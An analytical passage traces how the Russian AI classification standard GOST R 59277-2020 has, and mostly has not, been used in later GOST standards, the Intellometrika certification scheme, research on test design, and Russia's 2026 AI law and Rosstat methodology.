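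Two tools with the same eleven GOST entries can even end up in different tiers. Suppose one hospital buys a tool and another builds the same program for its own patients. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make their own devices without outside assessment under certain conditions, one being that no equivalent product on the market meets the patients' needs. On a plain reading, the in-house tool then doesn't meet the outside-assessment condition in Article 6 of the AI Act and isn't high-risk on that ground. If the hospital later used it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, it would probably become high-risk, because emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but at most the safety entry in its GOST profile would change.

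## How Russian standards, certification and law have used the classification

A normative reference is the best evidence that a document uses GOST R 59277-2020, because readers then need the classification to apply the document. An ordinary citation, such as a bibliography entry, shows that the writer knew the standard and may have borrowed from it. Similar categories in a document that doesn't name the standard aren't evidence of use, since both may have drawn on another source.

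Judging by references to it, the standard seems to have had little influence so far. The only normative reference found is in a draft on medical ethics. The clearest ordinary citations come from research by Garbuk and by Savenkova and Zamula.

### Other standards

The draft, "Artificial intelligence systems in healthcare. Ethical aspects", comes from the Moscow health department's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine. Andrey Ignatiev of HSE University (the Higher School of Economics) presented it at Moscow State University in March 2024 (TC 164, 2024). It has four normative references: two standards on the ethical assessment of research and innovation, GOST R 59277, and its companion on trust, GOST R 59276. His slides don't explain why GOST R 59277 is among them. The draft requires developers to involve medical staff in creating any system meant for their use, but none of the eleven criteria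 in GOST R 59277 classifies systems by their users.

It is unclear what became of the draft. A possible successor is GOST R 72484-2025, a standard for AI in health care reported by the news site www1.ru. Some of its provisions would suit a document on ethics. For example, users may correct or dispute a system's result and give the patient their own advice. But www1.ru doesn't connect the two documents, and even if the standard did grow out of the draft, the reference to the classification may have been dropped before approval. For now, the draft is evidence only of a plan in 2024 to rely on the classification.

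GOST R 72484-2025 also divides health-care systems in its own, much simpler way. It separates medical devices with AI, which diagnose diseases, monitor patients and analyse examinations, from AI-based services, which prepare reports, process data and chat with patients. The X-ray tool from the earlier example belongs with the medical devices. Its GOST R 59277 profile wouldn't show this directly, because a hospital chatbot also has "health care" as its type of activity and an informational function.

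The older series on AI in clinical medicine comes from the same Moscow centre as the ethics draft. Its opening part, *GOST R 59921.0-2022*, sets out the general requirements and terms for the series. It took effect 22 months after the classification but does not list GOST R 59277 among its seven normative references. Six of those references are to other parts of the series, any of which could cite the classification.

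The omission is more surprising in *GOST R 71752-2024*, which sets out what a customer should put in the technical assignment for an AI project. A GOST profile would be most useful here, since a hospital could use the eleven criteria as a checklist when ordering an X-ray tool. The standard's fourteen normative references include one on the quality of AI systems and one on AI terminology, but not the classification. Two of the fourteen, GOST R 55062 and GOST R 57193, are also among the classification's references.

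*GOST R 71536-2024*, on testing algorithms that assess the condition of roads, cites the companion standard on trust but not the classification. These are only a few of the committee's documents. TC 164 had 43 national standards and 33 preliminary ones by March 2024, so others may cite the classification. Rosstandart's catalogue lists only normative references, so it wouldn't show a mention in a standard's bibliography.

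### What a certifier needs

To certify the X-ray tool, an assessor would need a requirement (say, that it finds tumours as reliably as a radiologist), test images with confirmed diagnoses, and a threshold, such as the share of tumours the tool may miss. The tool's GOST profile includes none of these. At most, the assessor could use the profile's "health care" and "image recognition" labels to look for the relevant requirements in another standard, if one contains them.

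Some of TC 164's other standards come closer. *GOST R 59900-2021* sets typical requirements for the data samples that testers use to check AI systems in education, and the road standard describes test methods. Thresholds may come from a joint project with Indian partners, which HSE University announced in *White Papers of AI Conformity Assessment*. The partners plan to develop quality metrics and requirements for AI in health care and agriculture, including comparisons with a human operator. They also list the tasks that AI performs in each industry. This resembles sorting by type of activity, but the announcement doesn't mention GOST R 59277-2020, and dividing a subject by industry is too common to suggest a link.

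The committee has also sorted the risks of malfunctioning AI into a table that would help a certifier more than the eleven criteria do. The table, in the 2024 slides, lists threats to life, health and the environment, threats to information security, breaches of ethical norms, and uncertain product quality. For each, it shows whether the risk falls on the system's creators and users or on third parties. It separates threats to life and health from threats to information security, whereas the 2020 "safety" criterion could mean either. A certifier could use the table to decide what to test and on whose behalf, but it still contains no pass marks.

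### The Intellometrika scheme

Intellometrika is a voluntary certification scheme for AI that HSE University created and runs. Rosstandart registered it on 26 December 2023, according to HSE University's regulation on the scheme's governing body. The scheme's rules (HSE University, 2024) cover products, services, processes and management systems. Certification under these rules can't replace conformity assessments required by law.

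The rules offer nine procedures for certifying products. For mass-produced software, a certification body might test samples, examine how the developer produces the software, and carry out inspections after issuing the certificate. For a single item, it may only need to test that item. One procedure, for one-off items that will equip enterprises in Russia, relies on technical documentation alone.

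The rules name 17 GOST standards among the documents behind the scheme. Most concern certification in general, such as choosing samples or writing up test results. Only two are about AI: GOST R 59898-2021, on assessing the quality of AI systems, and GOST R 59276-2020, on ways of ensuring trust in them. Certifiers must take both into account when certifying an AI system. The classification isn't on the list, although the list is open-ended.

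GOST R 59276-2020 deals with the first obstacle TC 164 described in 2019, organizations' reluctance to use AI for critical tasks. It is easier to see why a certifier would want this standard than the classification, since a certificate is supposed to give buyers a reason to trust a product. But the standard contains "general provisions", according to its title, so the tests and thresholds for a particular product presumably have to come from elsewhere. The two standards have consecutive numbers and date from the same year, and the belief that the classification underlies Russian certification may partly come from confusing them.

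One part of Intellometrika does involve classification. In "technological identification", a certification body or laboratory decides whether a product belongs to a group of specialized products intended exclusively or mainly for creating and using AI. It compares the product's purpose and other features with the relevant standards, first using documents and then, if those aren't enough, testing the product. The answer is yes or no, which Mökander and colleagues call a Switch, so the decision doesn't need a profile under eleven criteria. For the general procedure, the rules refer to GOST R 51293-2022, a standard on identifying products of any kind.

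The scheme and the GOST also cover different things. The products in Intellometrika's list of objects are "artificial intelligence algorithms", while the GOST classifies systems. A certificate for the X-ray algorithm couldn't determine the classes that depend on each hospital's routine. The certificate form has spaces for two product codes, one of them for foreign trade, but none for a GOST class.

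Intellometrika could still influence binding rules, because one of its stated aims is to build the evidence for future technical regulations on AI, which are compulsory, unlike ordinary national standards. If regulators follow its example, the standards on quality and trust are more likely to become part of the law than the classification is.

Vladimir Los, a researcher at the Russian State University for the Humanities, doubts that Russian certification is that far along. In slides from 2026, he quotes the legal definition of certification and puts a question mark after "certification body". In other slides, he and a colleague complain that there are no mechanisms for checking whether AI models are safe and suitable, and that people use the word "intelligent" too loosely. The classification contains a definition of AI, which could help with the loose use of "intelligent", but it would hardly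 help with the lack of checks.

### Garbuk's classifier of functions

The classifier of "elementary intellectual functions" that Garbuk proposes would help a certifier more directly, because it concerns the design of tests.

A tester might first break the work of the X-ray tool into simpler functions, such as picking out a shape against a noisy background and comparing it with an earlier image, and then look up the class of each function. The class for picking out shapes might require test images with different amounts of noise, while the class for comparison might require pairs of images taken weeks or years apart. A developer of airport scanners could then reuse the part of the test plan for picking out shapes.

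Garbuk does not appear from the abstract to see this as a correction of the 2020 standard. He identifies a shortage of objective ways to assess AI systems under their planned operating conditions, and does not criticize the existing classes. The GOST standard classifies whole systems for the people who plan standards, while his scheme would classify functions for the people who test them. The same X-ray tool could have eleven GOST classes and several of Garbuk's. His paper cites the standard, but is therefore weak evidence that the committee has built on it.

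### From the 2020 concept to the 2026 law

The government approved its concept for regulating AI and robotics in August 2020, more than six months before the classification took effect, so the concept is unlikely to refer to it. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) explain in *What is "Regulatory Path" for Russia?* that the concept divided future regulation into law, ethics and technical rules. That division gives standards a role, but no special role to this one. All three writers work for Sberbank, which develops AI models and so has an interest in how AI is regulated.

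Public discussion of a bill "On Regulating AI Systems in Russia" began in February 2025. Neznamov and colleagues mention the law on information technology and data security, but not the classification, when describing what its drafters took into account. A different bill succeeded. Its drafters had softened it by June 2026, and SecurityLab judged that Sber's model would fit its "sovereign" category and Yandex's its "national" one. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July, as the legal news agency RAPSI reported. It became Federal Law No. 243-FZ, "On Support for the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation".

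The law took effect in September 2026, but Kommersant reports that the rules on sovereign and national models start only in March 2027. In fields where the government requires one of these models, organizations already using another may keep it until 1 September 2032, according to a summary on linux.org.ru. To obtain either status, a model must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

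The table compares the categories in the law and in a related draft decree with the GOST criteria.

| Category | What it depends on | Nearest GOST criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Large foundation model | Whether the model can serve as a basis for many services | Specialization, in part |
| Sovereign or national model | The model's Russian status, including the check on law and values | None |
| Fields where such a model may be compulsory | The use, for example in education or public administration | Type of activity |
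| Developer, service owner or operator | What a company does with the AI | None |

The law's central distinction concerns a model's links to Russia, and the classification has no criterion for that. If two schools used the same kind of agent for the same work, one built on a sovereign model and the other on a foreign model, the agents could have identical GOST profiles. But only the first would comply if the government made sovereign models compulsory in schools.

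No reference to the standard has been found in the law. News reports would probably not mention one, so the legal text itself would have to be checked. The implementing decrees are more likely to refer to the standard. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Vesti in September that the law's definitions made it possible to set criteria for the two statuses and decide where models with those statuses should be compulsory. In October, the government was still expected to issue six decrees, including one on where these models would be compulsory and one on access to training data, according to the publisher Open Systems, which reported from a forum on the law.

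At the forum, Alexander Krainov, a director at Yandex, recalled proposals to allow only certain models in medicine and objected that booking an appointment is a very different task from making a diagnosis. The standard's "type of activity" criterion is also too broad to separate these tasks, since both are health care, but it could do so in combination with the criteria for safety and control functions. The drafters of a decree could therefore use several GOST criteria to limit a requirement to diagnosis, though nobody at the forum is reported to have suggested this. Participants did mention a different GOST, on secure software development, which will soon include measures specific to AI.

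### The case for and against a light law

At the same forum, Ivan Lebedev, the deputy digital minister, defended the law as a framework that creates conditions for development instead of restrictions. He argued that clear rules attract investment and that Russia would eventually have fallen behind without them. Krainov was more relieved than enthusiastic. He thought earlier proposals would have killed the technology, and that the law's main achievement was that it contained no bans. Many developers also seem relaxed about regulation. Neznamov and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of developers who saw it as a major obstacle fell from 35% in 2021 to 22% in 2023.

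The same ministry is among those arguing for tighter control. CNews' *Russians Will Be Saved from Dangerous AI at Ozon and Wildberries* (August 2026) described a draft decree that would put the ministry in charge of AI safety. In its materials, the ministry argues that AI could endanger people's lives and health if the state does not control it, and estimates the cost to developers, service owners and operators at nearly 3 billion roubles. Business lobbyists tried to exempt online marketplaces because of the expense, but the ministry refused. Experts whom CNews consulted agreed with the ministry, saying that ordinary people most often encounter AI's harmful effects when shopping online.

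Krainov described the law as having no bans, but that may not stay true for long. Once a decree requires sovereign or national models in a field, other models will be excluded from it after the transition period. A light law lets specialists write better rules later, but until they do, a company selling software to schools can't be sure which models it may use.

### State support and statistics

Izvestia reported in August 2026 that the government also plans to support Russian developers of large models with cheaper data-centre rental, simpler paperwork and common tests. The tests fit Rosstandart's current emphasis on testing over classification. There is no evidence so far that the GOST classes affect who receives this support or which products enter the official register of Russian software, but ruling this out would require checking the rules for both.

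The state statistics service has its own categories. A methodology that Rosstat approved in August 2025 divides AI technologies into five types:

- processing visual data, including computer vision
- processing sound, including speech recognition and synthesis
- processing text
- supporting decisions and control
- making AI itself more efficient, for example by automating machine learning

Rosstat's types are closest to the GOST's criterion of information-processing methods, but they mix the kind of data with the purpose. The X-ray tool would count as visual data processing, while a program that controls a robot would come under decisions and control even if it relied on a camera. Rosstat also publishes its figures by economic activity, which resembles the GOST's type-of-activity criterion, but economic statistics are commonly organized this way, so the similarity isn't evidence of borrowing.

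Rosstat's definition of AI is almost the same as the one in clause 3.18 of the standard, but this isn't strong evidence that Rosstat used the standard. Its footnote gives the source as the presidential decree on AI of October 2019, which is older than the standard. Elsewhere in the methodology, Rosstat does cite GOST standards, for its definitions of geographic information systems and data centres.
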